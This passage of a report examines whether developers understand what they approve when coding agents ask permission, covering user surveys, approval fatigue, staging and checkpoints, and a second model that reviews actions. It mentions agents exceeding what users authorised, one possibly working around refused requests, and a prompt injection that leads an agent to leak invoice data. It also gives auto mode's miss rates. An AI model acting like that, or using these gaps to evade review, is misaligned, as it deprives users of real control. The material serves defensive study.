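Sharma and colleagues built a checker that compares each package version with the registry before the agent can write it to the manifest. In 39 of the 42 runs where Opus 5.5 first declared an old version, the checker got it to switch to the latest release. But the checker's message goes to the model, so the user may never learn that anything needed correcting. Requiring the latest release also conflicts with pnpm's one-day wait, because pnpm blocks a version published an hour ago while the checker requires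 it. A user could reasonably want either the checker, which protects against flaws in old versions, or the wait, which protects against attacks through new ones.

*While the Coding Agent Is Still Setting Up the Environment*, a commentary on Bagmar and Saraf's study, suggests that the harness should pause before an installation and display the package's name, registry and version separately. For Datasette and LLM, that would still leave out most of the packages installed. The harness could list the others from pip's dry-run report, and with npm it could name the packages whose scripts are waiting for approval.

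## Do users read and understand what they are asked to approve?

A prompt that named every package and install script would help only if the user read and understood it. About half of the developers in one 2026 survey said they read approval prompts carefully. When Anthropic had a dangerous command planted among ordinary ones, paid testers approved it about six times in seven. There is much less evidence on whether people understand the prompts they read.

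### What developers say about their own attention

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether a larger group recognised the same patterns. All 115 answered the questions about understanding, but only 107 answered those about permission requests, because the other eight had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

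| Survey answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully understands what the agent does | 73.0% | 115 |
| Has doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed | 62.6% | 115 |
| Pays close attention to permissions | 70.1% | 107 |
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% | 107 |
| Skims them | 33.6% | 107 |
| Approves by default | 20.6% | 107 |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% | 107 |

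A person can understand how an agent works and still doubt a particular claim it makes, as one respondent wrote. But the 73% is probably too high. Salerno and colleagues caution that people usually overrate their own understanding, and almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain theirs rather than tick a box, described it as partial or absent. One said they understood only the output and "only observable things".

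The answers about attention also depend on the question. The share of people who said they paid close attention to permissions was 22 percentage points higher than the share who said they read the requests carefully. Someone could pay close attention to permissions without reading the requests carefully, for example by choosing which folders the agent can reach and then clicking through the prompts. Still, a gap that large within one survey is a reason not to rely much on either figure.

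About three quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only access. More than half said they would never let an agent read sensitive data (61.7%) or give it administrator rights (56.1%).

These rules are sensible, but users can apply them only if the prompt shows what kind of action they are approving. In the `cargo build` example, a developer who would never knowingly let an agent read an SSH key could approve the command without realizing that they had broken their own rule. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

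Interviewees gave several reasons for paying less attention. One stopped caring after many similar requests. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third said that with a deadline three hours away, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so a tool shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants similar requests approved automatically. The "don't ask again" button offers automatic approval when users are most tired of the prompts.

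Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented. They also didn't ask which tool each survey respondent used, although the tools differ greatly in how often they prompt users for approval.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers can review an agent's code at any time after it is written, but they have to judge an agent's action before it happens, often while doing something else. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 how they review code and approve actions.

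About half of the respondents (105 of 202) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and the 61% includes every developer who said they often approved at least one of them without a close look. The shares for single types were much lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. Some quick approvals are reasonable, because the action is familiar or can do little harm.

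Even so, about one in five respondents often let an agent read secrets without checking closely. Those who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate.

Only 20% of respondents (41 of 203) reported logging or auditing what their agents did, while 56% inspected diffs. Many developers therefore check the code but don't routinely check anything that would reveal an edited shell configuration. Since 79% of respondents used Claude Code, which saves transcripts by default, many probably had a log they never opened.

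Users who inspected diffs also paid closer attention to four types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. This may be because a diff gives people something concrete to check, as Wu and colleagues suggest, or because people who read diffs are generally more careful.

Respondents who knew about the dangers of agents tended to be less careful. Of the 147 who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who had not. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, since people who use agents a lot might both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other respondents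 for six of the seven types of action.

The survey doesn't establish that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because it can't show whether the knowledge or the habit came first, and the comparison group was small (46 people). But the result also doesn't support the hope that general warnings about agents will make people read individual prompts.

Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions and discarded 251 of the rest because respondents finished implausibly fast. They also didn't ask whether respondents had approved some commands in advance, so two people who gave the same answer may have seen very different numbers of prompts.

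### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Usage data doesn't rely on people to judge their own habits accurately. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Anthropic gave no sample or time period for either figure, so the rise may only reflect a different way of counting.

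The 93% approval rate can't show by itself that users don't read what they approve, though many people cite it as proof. Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous. A careful developer refuses those ten, plus twenty harmless ones because they would prefer another approach. A careless developer refuses thirty at random, most likely including none of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97%, so telling them apart requires knowing which commands each one refused.

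Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. It also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that people read some of what appears on their screens. But the two rates would differ even if everyone read everything, because users may reject a plan when they want the work done differently, and a command to run the tests rarely gives them such a reason.

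The 97% approval rate also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips nearly all checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The approval rate therefore includes few decisions by the people most tired of prompts.

As of June 2026, almost half of the active command-line users had also written their own rule for allowing shell commands. Many of these rules cover an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. A rule that allows any `python` command lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends data. Some users must have known this and accepted it for convenience. Others may have thought they were allowing only one familiar tool, but the usage data can't show how many did.

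### When the command is dangerous

Anthropic also ran a test that comes closer to measuring attention. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

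The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The model blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that the model would have allowed.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the planted prompt. If it didn't, the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have differed from the rest in other ways.

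Even early in a session, when they had answered few prompts, testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, which matters more for disclosure than the later decline. Fatigue from that session can't explain most of those failures. The testers may have had a habit of clicking through dialogs after years of doing so, they may not have recognised the danger, or they may not have cared much about a computer that wasn't theirs. A tool that only reduced the number of prompts would address just one of these causes.

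People would probably do better on their own machines, because the testers had no files of their own at stake and were being paid to finish a task. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them either more careful overall or more focused on the code. Anthropic published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. An independent repetition with developers working on their own projects would be very useful.

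Anthropic's data from real sessions suggests the same but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had presumably approved many of the harmful actions in the manual approval sessions. But people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the manual approval figure even if they read every prompt.

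Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done happened because a person explicitly approved them.

In surveys, 47.7% of respondents say they read requests carefully, but testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. These figures measure different things in different people, and someone can read a command carefully and still miss what is wrong with it. Where surveys and observed behaviour conflict on how well users protect themselves, observed behaviour deserves more weight, because people tend to describe their habits as better than they are. Surveys are more useful for learning what logs don't record, such as why someone clicked "yes", what they thought they were approving, and which actions they would have refused had they known.

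### Does experience make people more careful?

Claude Code's users give it more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does between one message from the user and the next.)

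Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise agents differently, but not necessarily less. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder interprets the same figures more sceptically in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, writing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

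Anthropic's explanation is plausible for the quality of the work, which is mostly why people interrupt. According to Anthropic, the most common reason for interrupting Claude was to give it missing technical context or correct it (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action. Similarly, 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

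*SWE-chat* (2026), the paper that introduced the public collection of coding sessions, also found that users often intervened. In the Claude Code sessions, they interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They interrupted or objected to half of the agent's responses if corrections sent after it had finished are included.

However, interrupting the agent is a poor safeguard against unwanted effects on the system, because an install script can finish within seconds. A developer who notices that the agent has chosen the wrong design can ask for another one, but it is too late to interrupt a program once it has copied a key.

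The comparison between new and experienced users doesn't establish that any one person became more trusting, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with agents from the start. Anthropic's data also ends in early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Auto mode is now the default, so many people no longer see most of the prompts covered by these studies.

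### Earlier experiments with notices and permission screens

People clicked through consent screens long before coding agents existed. In the early 2000s, many free programs came with spyware or advertising software and disclosed it in the licence agreement, which users had to accept before installation. Nathaniel Good and colleagues studied whether a clearer notice would change what people installed.

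A 2005 experiment on software installation had 31 participants. According to the abstract quoted in *Study on User Consent and Spyware* (2005) on Eric Goldman's blog, people noticed short notices more often than long licences and found them more useful, but the notices had no significant effect on what they installed. Many regretted their choices when they were told what they had agreed to. The abstract also reports that people would often install a program if they thought it useful enough, regardless of what came with it, but that privacy and security mattered when they could choose between two similar programs.

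*Noticing Notice* (Good, Grossklags and colleagues, 2007) reports a second, larger experiment with a different result. In it, 222 people considered three programs with their brand names removed: a weather service, a browser toolbar and a file-sharing program. Everyone could read the full licence, and 64 people saw nothing more. Another 80 also saw a short summary before installation, and the remaining 78 saw the same summary immediately afterwards, with a chance to uninstall.

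Showing a summary before installation significantly reduced the number of programs people installed, and showing it afterwards led a significant number of people to uninstall. The earlier experiment may have been too small to detect such an effect. Even with these short notices, many people installed a program and later regretted it.

The participants' survey answers fit poorly with what they did. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave an average of 6.4 to the statement that they installed a program only if they knew exactly what it did. But only 1.4% said they often read licences thoroughly, and 66.2% said they rarely read or even browsed them.

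For *Trained to accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to accept when the dialog looked like a licence agreement. Polite wording lowered acceptance, as did buttons that made it clear the choice was voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory licence screens had taught people to accept anything that resembled one. The users had installed privacy software, so indifference to privacy is an unlikely explanation. Wu and colleagues similarly found developers who knew about incidents and still clicked through.

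When someone installed an Android app in the early 2010s, the phone listed what the app would be able to do, such as read contacts or send text messages. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues tested this screen in *Android Permissions* (2012) with an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

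That study tested comprehension by asking people what a permission meant and checking their answers, whereas Salerno and colleagues asked developers to rate their own understanding. Anthropic's testers had to notice a command and recognise that it was dangerous, so those who failed could have overlooked the command or misunderstood it. None of the recent studies showed developers a real approval prompt and asked them to predict what would change on the computer, which would be the most direct test of informed consent.

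### What carries over to coding agents

Users very probably become habituated to permission prompts, as they did to licence agreements. A licence appeared once per program, while Anthropic estimates that developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day because of Claude Code's prompts, so a habit of clicking "yes" should form faster. Zhong and colleagues write that some users turn all prompts off and accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

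Timing probably matters too. Good and colleagues suggest that someone who has just decided to install a program may be too committed to change course. A developer whose agent is halfway through a task is in much the same position, and also has a deadline to meet. A notice that comes afterwards can still help if the user can undo the change, as the participants who uninstalled did. Experiments with better-designed prompts would be needed to show whether they help developers as well.

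The acceptance rates in Good and colleagues' study are harder to apply to coding agents. The researchers chose programs that did things people might well object to, so a high installation rate was a bad sign. Most commands from a coding agent are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly desirable.

Users also lose less by refusing a coding agent's request than by declining a software licence. Someone who declined a licence could not use the program, whereas an agent that is denied one command usually looks for another way to do the job. That should make people freer to refuse, but it also makes a refusal less effective. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal.

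Developers probably also understand more than the students and phone users in the older experiments. Most can read a simple command, and many keep their work in Git, so they know they can restore it. But even experts don't know what is in a script they haven't read, and their experience may lead them to approve a familiar command such as `python3 setup.py` too quickly.

### People who cannot read code

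Many people who use coding agents don't work in software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and a model inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of them. Most of the largest occupational groups, including business and finance, the arts, and management, were outside software. Management, sales, and law were among the fastest-growing groups.

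In sessions that produced code, people who don't work in software reached what Anthropic calls verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people who do. Verified success requires firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

But a successful session doesn't show that the user understood the approval prompts. Suppose a lawyer asks for a script that finds missing clauses in contracts, approves forty commands without understanding any of them, and gets a working script. Anthropic would count the session as a success whatever else had changed on the lawyer's computer. Users made only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, including which commands to run, so Claude chose most of the commands.

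Anthropic also rated each user's expertise in the subject of the task, not in programming. A lawyer who knew which clauses to look for could be rated an expert without being able to read the script. The results for "novices" therefore can't be used as results for people who don't code.

The surveys don't show whether people who can't read code understand what they approve. Salerno and colleagues studied software practitioners. Slightly over half of Wu and colleagues' respondents were software developers or engineers, and the results don't separate out any respondents who couldn't read code. *SWE-chat* includes "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent writes all the code, but the users in those sessions may still be able to read it.

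The older experiments are probably a better guide to people who don't code, because their participants were ordinary computer and phone users. Only 3% of Android users could answer three questions about permissions written in everyday language, so people who don't code are unlikely to do better with shell commands. Reading more carefully or seeing fewer prompts wouldn't help them much.

Users could ask the agent what a command does before approving it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, agents answered most direct questions about their own work correctly. But those questions were about work the agents had already done, and an agent that hasn't opened a package's install script can't explain what the script is about to do. Researchers could test how well such explanations work fairly easily by showing real prompts to people who don't program, with and without the agent's explanation,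 and asking them what they expect to happen to their computer.

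## Which designs show consequences before they become permanent?

People who can't read a command may be able to judge its result if the tool shows it to them before it becomes permanent. Plans and dry runs predict the result, while staging shows the actual changes and keeps them away from the real files until the user accepts them. Neither approach can undo sending a password to a stranger, so preventing that still depends on a good decision before the program runs.

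### Plans and dry runs

In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude explores the project and writes a plan in ordinary language. The user can approve the plan, ask for changes or edit it directly before Claude changes any source files.

A plan describes only what the agent intends to do, and agents don't always follow their plans. Even an accurate plan can leave out harmful effects. "Install the dependencies and run the tests" could accurately describe a session in which a package's script copies a login key.

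Planning can itself have effects. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, Claude can run shell commands while it plans, and by default a second model, not the user, reviews them. In terminal sessions where the user has made available the mode that skips nearly all checks, most of these commands run without review, and Claude Code doesn't block edits during planning.

When users approve a plan, they also choose how much they will see afterwards. The first option, "Yes, and use auto mode", lets Claude carry out the plan without routine prompts. Users who want to approve each edit have to choose the second option. Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, but at this prompt it approves the plan, so someone trying to leave plan mode could approve the plan by mistake.

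In a dry run, a program prints what it would do instead of doing it. pip and npm both offer dry runs, and `make -n` prints the commands that a build would run. Because the prediction comes from the program itself, it is more reliable than a model's description, but it covers only what the program's author chose to include. If a build command starts a script, `make -n` prints that command but doesn't list the files the script would delete.

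### How YoloFS holds changes back

YoloFS, a filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, lets an agent's commands run but keeps their changes from reaching the real files until the user accepts them, so nobody has to predict what a command will do to files. It sits on top of the computer's existing filesystem, and every command the agent runs accesses the whole disk through it. YoloFS therefore holds back a deletion whether the command uses `rm` or a line of Python.

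When a command changes a file, YoloFS applies the change to a copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves it in place. Later commands run against the new state, so the agent can continue working as if the original files had changed. YoloFS also records each change in a journal.

After every command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its journal, so the agent can't hide a mistake by going back.

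Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS has to control access beforehand. Users can allow or deny all access to a file or folder, make it read-only, or have YoloFS ask them first, either for any access or only for changes. A rule for a folder covers everything inside it, except where a more specific rule applies. If a command needs permission, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the file's path, the operation and the program's name. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

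Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with the malicious `cargo build`. The agent starts the build without asking the user for permission. When the dependency's script tries to read the user's SSH key, YoloFS pauses the script because, by default, YoloFS asks before allowing access to the home folder. The user sees the request and denies it.

When the command ends, the agent sees the denied request and the files that the script changed. It recognises the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and tries another dependency. At the end of the session, the user runs `yolo review`, which lists the remaining changes and the access decisions. The user can then apply the changes to the real files with `yolo commit` or discard them with `yolo abort`, neither of which the agent can do.

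This example is hypothetical and assumes that the agent recognises the attack. Even if the agent didn't, the user would have answered a question about a specific file instead of an opaque build command. People who don't program might not know what `~/.ssh/id_rsa` is, but a harness could explain that it is a key for logging in to other computers. That would be much easier than explaining everything a build might do.

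### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code with YoloFS on the 11 small projects in which a routine command also did hidden damage. Claude Code had failed to prevent the damage in ten of them without YoloFS. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes. In one project, a command that was supposed to check code for errors deleted two files. Claude called this "unusual for a linting tool" and went back to the previous snapshot.

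In the other three projects, Claude detected the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which Claude treated as a normal part of deployment. Another replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and Claude treated the new content as safe. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them.

The experiment doesn't show that a user would have done so, because no people took part. The projects were tiny, so a reviewer would have had few changes to check. Real sessions can produce far more. In a separate performance test, Zhong and colleagues built the Linux kernel and committed over 100,000 files. Nobody would read a list that long, so a review screen would need to put unexpected changes first, such as those outside the project.

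On 112 routine one-step tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4, mostly because it doesn't ask about work inside the project. Codex also averaged 0.4, so YoloFS's advantage over Codex is the information in its prompts. The comparison with Claude Code predates auto mode, so a user who switched from the default settings to YoloFS today might see more prompts, though each would be about access to a particular file.

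YoloFS is fast enough for everyday use, with read and write speeds within about 2% of an ordinary filesystem. However, it has a serious limitation: it controls only files. By default, commands can read files inside the project without permission, and YoloFS doesn't restrict network access. A malicious build script could therefore read the passwords in a project's settings file and send them to an attacker, who would still have them if the user then aborted the session. Aborting also wouldn't undo a change to an online database or recall an email.

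It also runs only on Linux. Zhong and colleagues published the code and connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI, but people who use these agents on Macs or Windows computers can't use it directly.

### What current tools can undo

Claude Code has a simpler way to reverse changes. It saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, and the user can return to one with the `/rewind` command. Unlike staging, this lets the agent change the real files immediately, so the user has to notice a problem and then go back.

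According to Anthropic, checkpoints track edits made by Claude's file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands. If Claude deletes a file with `rm`, rewinding doesn't bring it back. The same limitation applies in Anthropic's developer kit for building agents, except for files that an editing tool had also modified in the main conversation. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same limitation in another coding agent, CodeBuddy Code.

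| Method | What it can restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code checkpoints | Edits by its file-editing tools, for the last 100 checkpoints | Shell commands, most edits by subagents, linked files |
| CodeBuddy Code checkpoints | Edits by its file-editing tools | Shell commands, most changes from outside the session |
| Git | Committed versions of the files it tracks | Ignored files, everything outside the project |
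| YoloFS | File changes by any agent command, until the user commits them | Network traffic, secrets already read |

The edits that a harness can show exactly are also the ones it can undo. The mode that accepts edits automatically also lets Claude run `rm` and `sed` on project files, and rewinding wouldn't undo their changes. Users might turn on this mode because they expect to be able to rewind.

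Rewinding can also make a change harder to trace. If the user restores both the code and the conversation, the later messages are removed from the conversation, including those about any shell commands Claude ran. The files those commands changed stay as they are, and Claude would continue with no record of the changes in the conversation.

When a user rewinds, Claude Code doesn't restore files that are symbolic or hard links, which make the same file reachable from more than one place. These include many package files installed by pnpm and some people's personal configuration files. Claude Code warns the user how many files it skipped, but it lists their names only in a debug log, which the user has to turn on before rewinding. By default, it also deletes a session's saved versions about 30 days after the last one. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

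### When the danger lies in an earlier step

Neither staging nor checkpoints can recall a file once the agent has sent it. The user has to refuse beforehand, but the agent's request to send the file may look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

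The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable. The problem is what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. A coding agent could cause the same problem by copying customer records into a test file and later asking to run `git push`, the usual command for uploading a project. YoloFS's prompts have this weakness too, because each one covers only a single attempt to access a file.

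Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact action, and the combined effect of that action and the agent's earlier steps. In the example, the screen shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice data and that sending it would give that data to the auditor. The user can open the records of the earlier steps to check this. The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the instruction, so the user still has to decide that.

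Behind the screen, a monitor keeps track of where each file's contents came from. If the agent creates a file *z* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the recorded history *L* of the new file must include the histories of all its inputs:

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₖ)

This rule is deliberately cautious, because it counts an input even if little or none of it ended up in the new file. A legitimate summary also comes from the raw data, so the monitor has to check how the agent made the file as well as what it used. It then classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if part of the history is missing, unknown. The monitor doesn't treat missing history as a sign that the action is safe.

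In a test of the screen, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The researchers divided the volunteers equally among four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
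| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the relevant facts. The new screen, which organised those facts around the consequence, may have helped further, but the study was too small to establish this. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new screen than with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

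Like the second version, approval prompts in coding agents usually show the exact command but not the earlier steps that matter. But the better versions took longer. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take almost an hour, so this kind of screen makes sense only for a few important actions. People might also become less careful on a real computer, where far fewer than half of all requests are dangerous.

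The volunteers' screens always showed correct information, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately. It detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. When it also blocked actions it had flagged or couldn't classify, harmful runs fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another, but each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

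These results depend on a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, the monitor detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 86% with the complete record. Coding agents' records are often incomplete because a shell command can read files without the harness recording it. YoloFS could fill some of these gaps, but it doesn't record reads that its rules already allow.

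### Do rules set in advance protect people better?

Users could also decide once which kinds of action an agent may take. In theory, they would then see fewer prompts and make the important decisions before they were tired or in a hurry. The experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), tested this idea with 113 people who didn't work in software.

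The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven went beyond them. For example, the agent tried to read the user's private messages and buy a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

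| How the agent got permission | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Review by a model, with some actions passed to the participant | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The people who set rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After adjustment, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action, and 14.5 points lower than that of people who had a model's help. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Setting rules led to fewer prompts, but it didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent on the rules.

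Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions until the tool tried to act. Most of the unrequested actions therefore led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of these 199 prompts. Another 15 unrequested actions ran automatically because a participant had chosen "allow".

Broad categories may be one reason, since someone who wants the agent to book a taxi can't choose "never" for spending money. But this doesn't explain the choices about private information, which none of the requested tasks needed. Choosing "never" would have blocked both attempts to access it and left those tasks unaffected, yet only 10 of the 35 participants did so. Participants didn't know what the agent would try to do, so keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible.

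It is harder to explain why this group so often approved the prompts it saw. It approved 67% of the prompts for unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Some of the most cautious people had chosen "never" and therefore saw fewer of these prompts, which would raise the approval rate. That can't be the whole explanation, because even counting the actions covered by "never" rules, 60% of unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the other. Perhaps people relaxed once they had set rules, although they didn't report feeling reliably more in control than the other groups did.

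Someone who approves an unrequested action may still be giving meaningful consent. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Nearly everyone who saw the request to call the airport and confirm a flight approved it, and many may have found it helpful. Yan measured whether people kept the agent to its original task, not whether they understood what they approved. The simulation also involved no real money or messages. Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

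Applying such rules to coding agents would be difficult. Yan built a program that sorts tools into categories by their names and descriptions. In a simulated test, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A coding agent's shell tool can delete files, send data and read private information, so its description is little help in predicting what a particular command will do. YoloFS avoids this problem for files because its rules apply to the access itself.

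### Review by a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model makes most decisions about whether to allow an action. Anthropic made this mode the built-in default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Edits inside the project folder usually skip the second model's review, as do file searches and other tools that can't change anything.

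For the remaining actions, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. As Anthropic described it in March, the model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the output of earlier commands, which might contain hidden instructions. A quick first check flags suspicious actions. The model then examines these more carefully and blocks any it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user authorised.

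Anthropic has published several measures of how often auto mode fails to stop something dangerous.

| Test | Published | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of Claude going too far at Anthropic | March 2026 | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | March 2026 | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | August 2026 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | August 2026 | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

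The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use because it comes from actions Claude actually tried to take. But it represents only about nine missed actions, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewing model. The August tests used planted commands and deliberate attacks, so they don't show whether auto mode has become better at stopping an agent that goes too far while trying to complete its task. Auto mode rarely gets in the way of ordinary work. In March, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees.

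Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks that hide instructions in web pages and other content. None of 720 attacks succeeded against newer Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with a similar feature. This result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without it. OpenAI also released a new version of its feature shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

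Yan cites a more independent stress test by Ji and colleagues, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded what the user had authorised when the request was deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic found much the same in the cases it missed in March, where the reviewing model usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

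Automatic review also can't solve the problem of opaque commands. The reviewing model examines code that the agent wrote during the session, but a dependency's build script usually isn't part of the conversation. By default, auto mode lets the agent install packages that the project already lists. It is therefore unlikely to block `cargo build` in a project with a malicious dependency.

Auto mode mostly replaces the user's decision instead of informing it. Anthropic calls the reviewing model a "substitute for a human approver". The user gets no explanation of what an allowed action might do. When the model blocks an action, Claude gets the explanation and tries another approach. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask for clarification.

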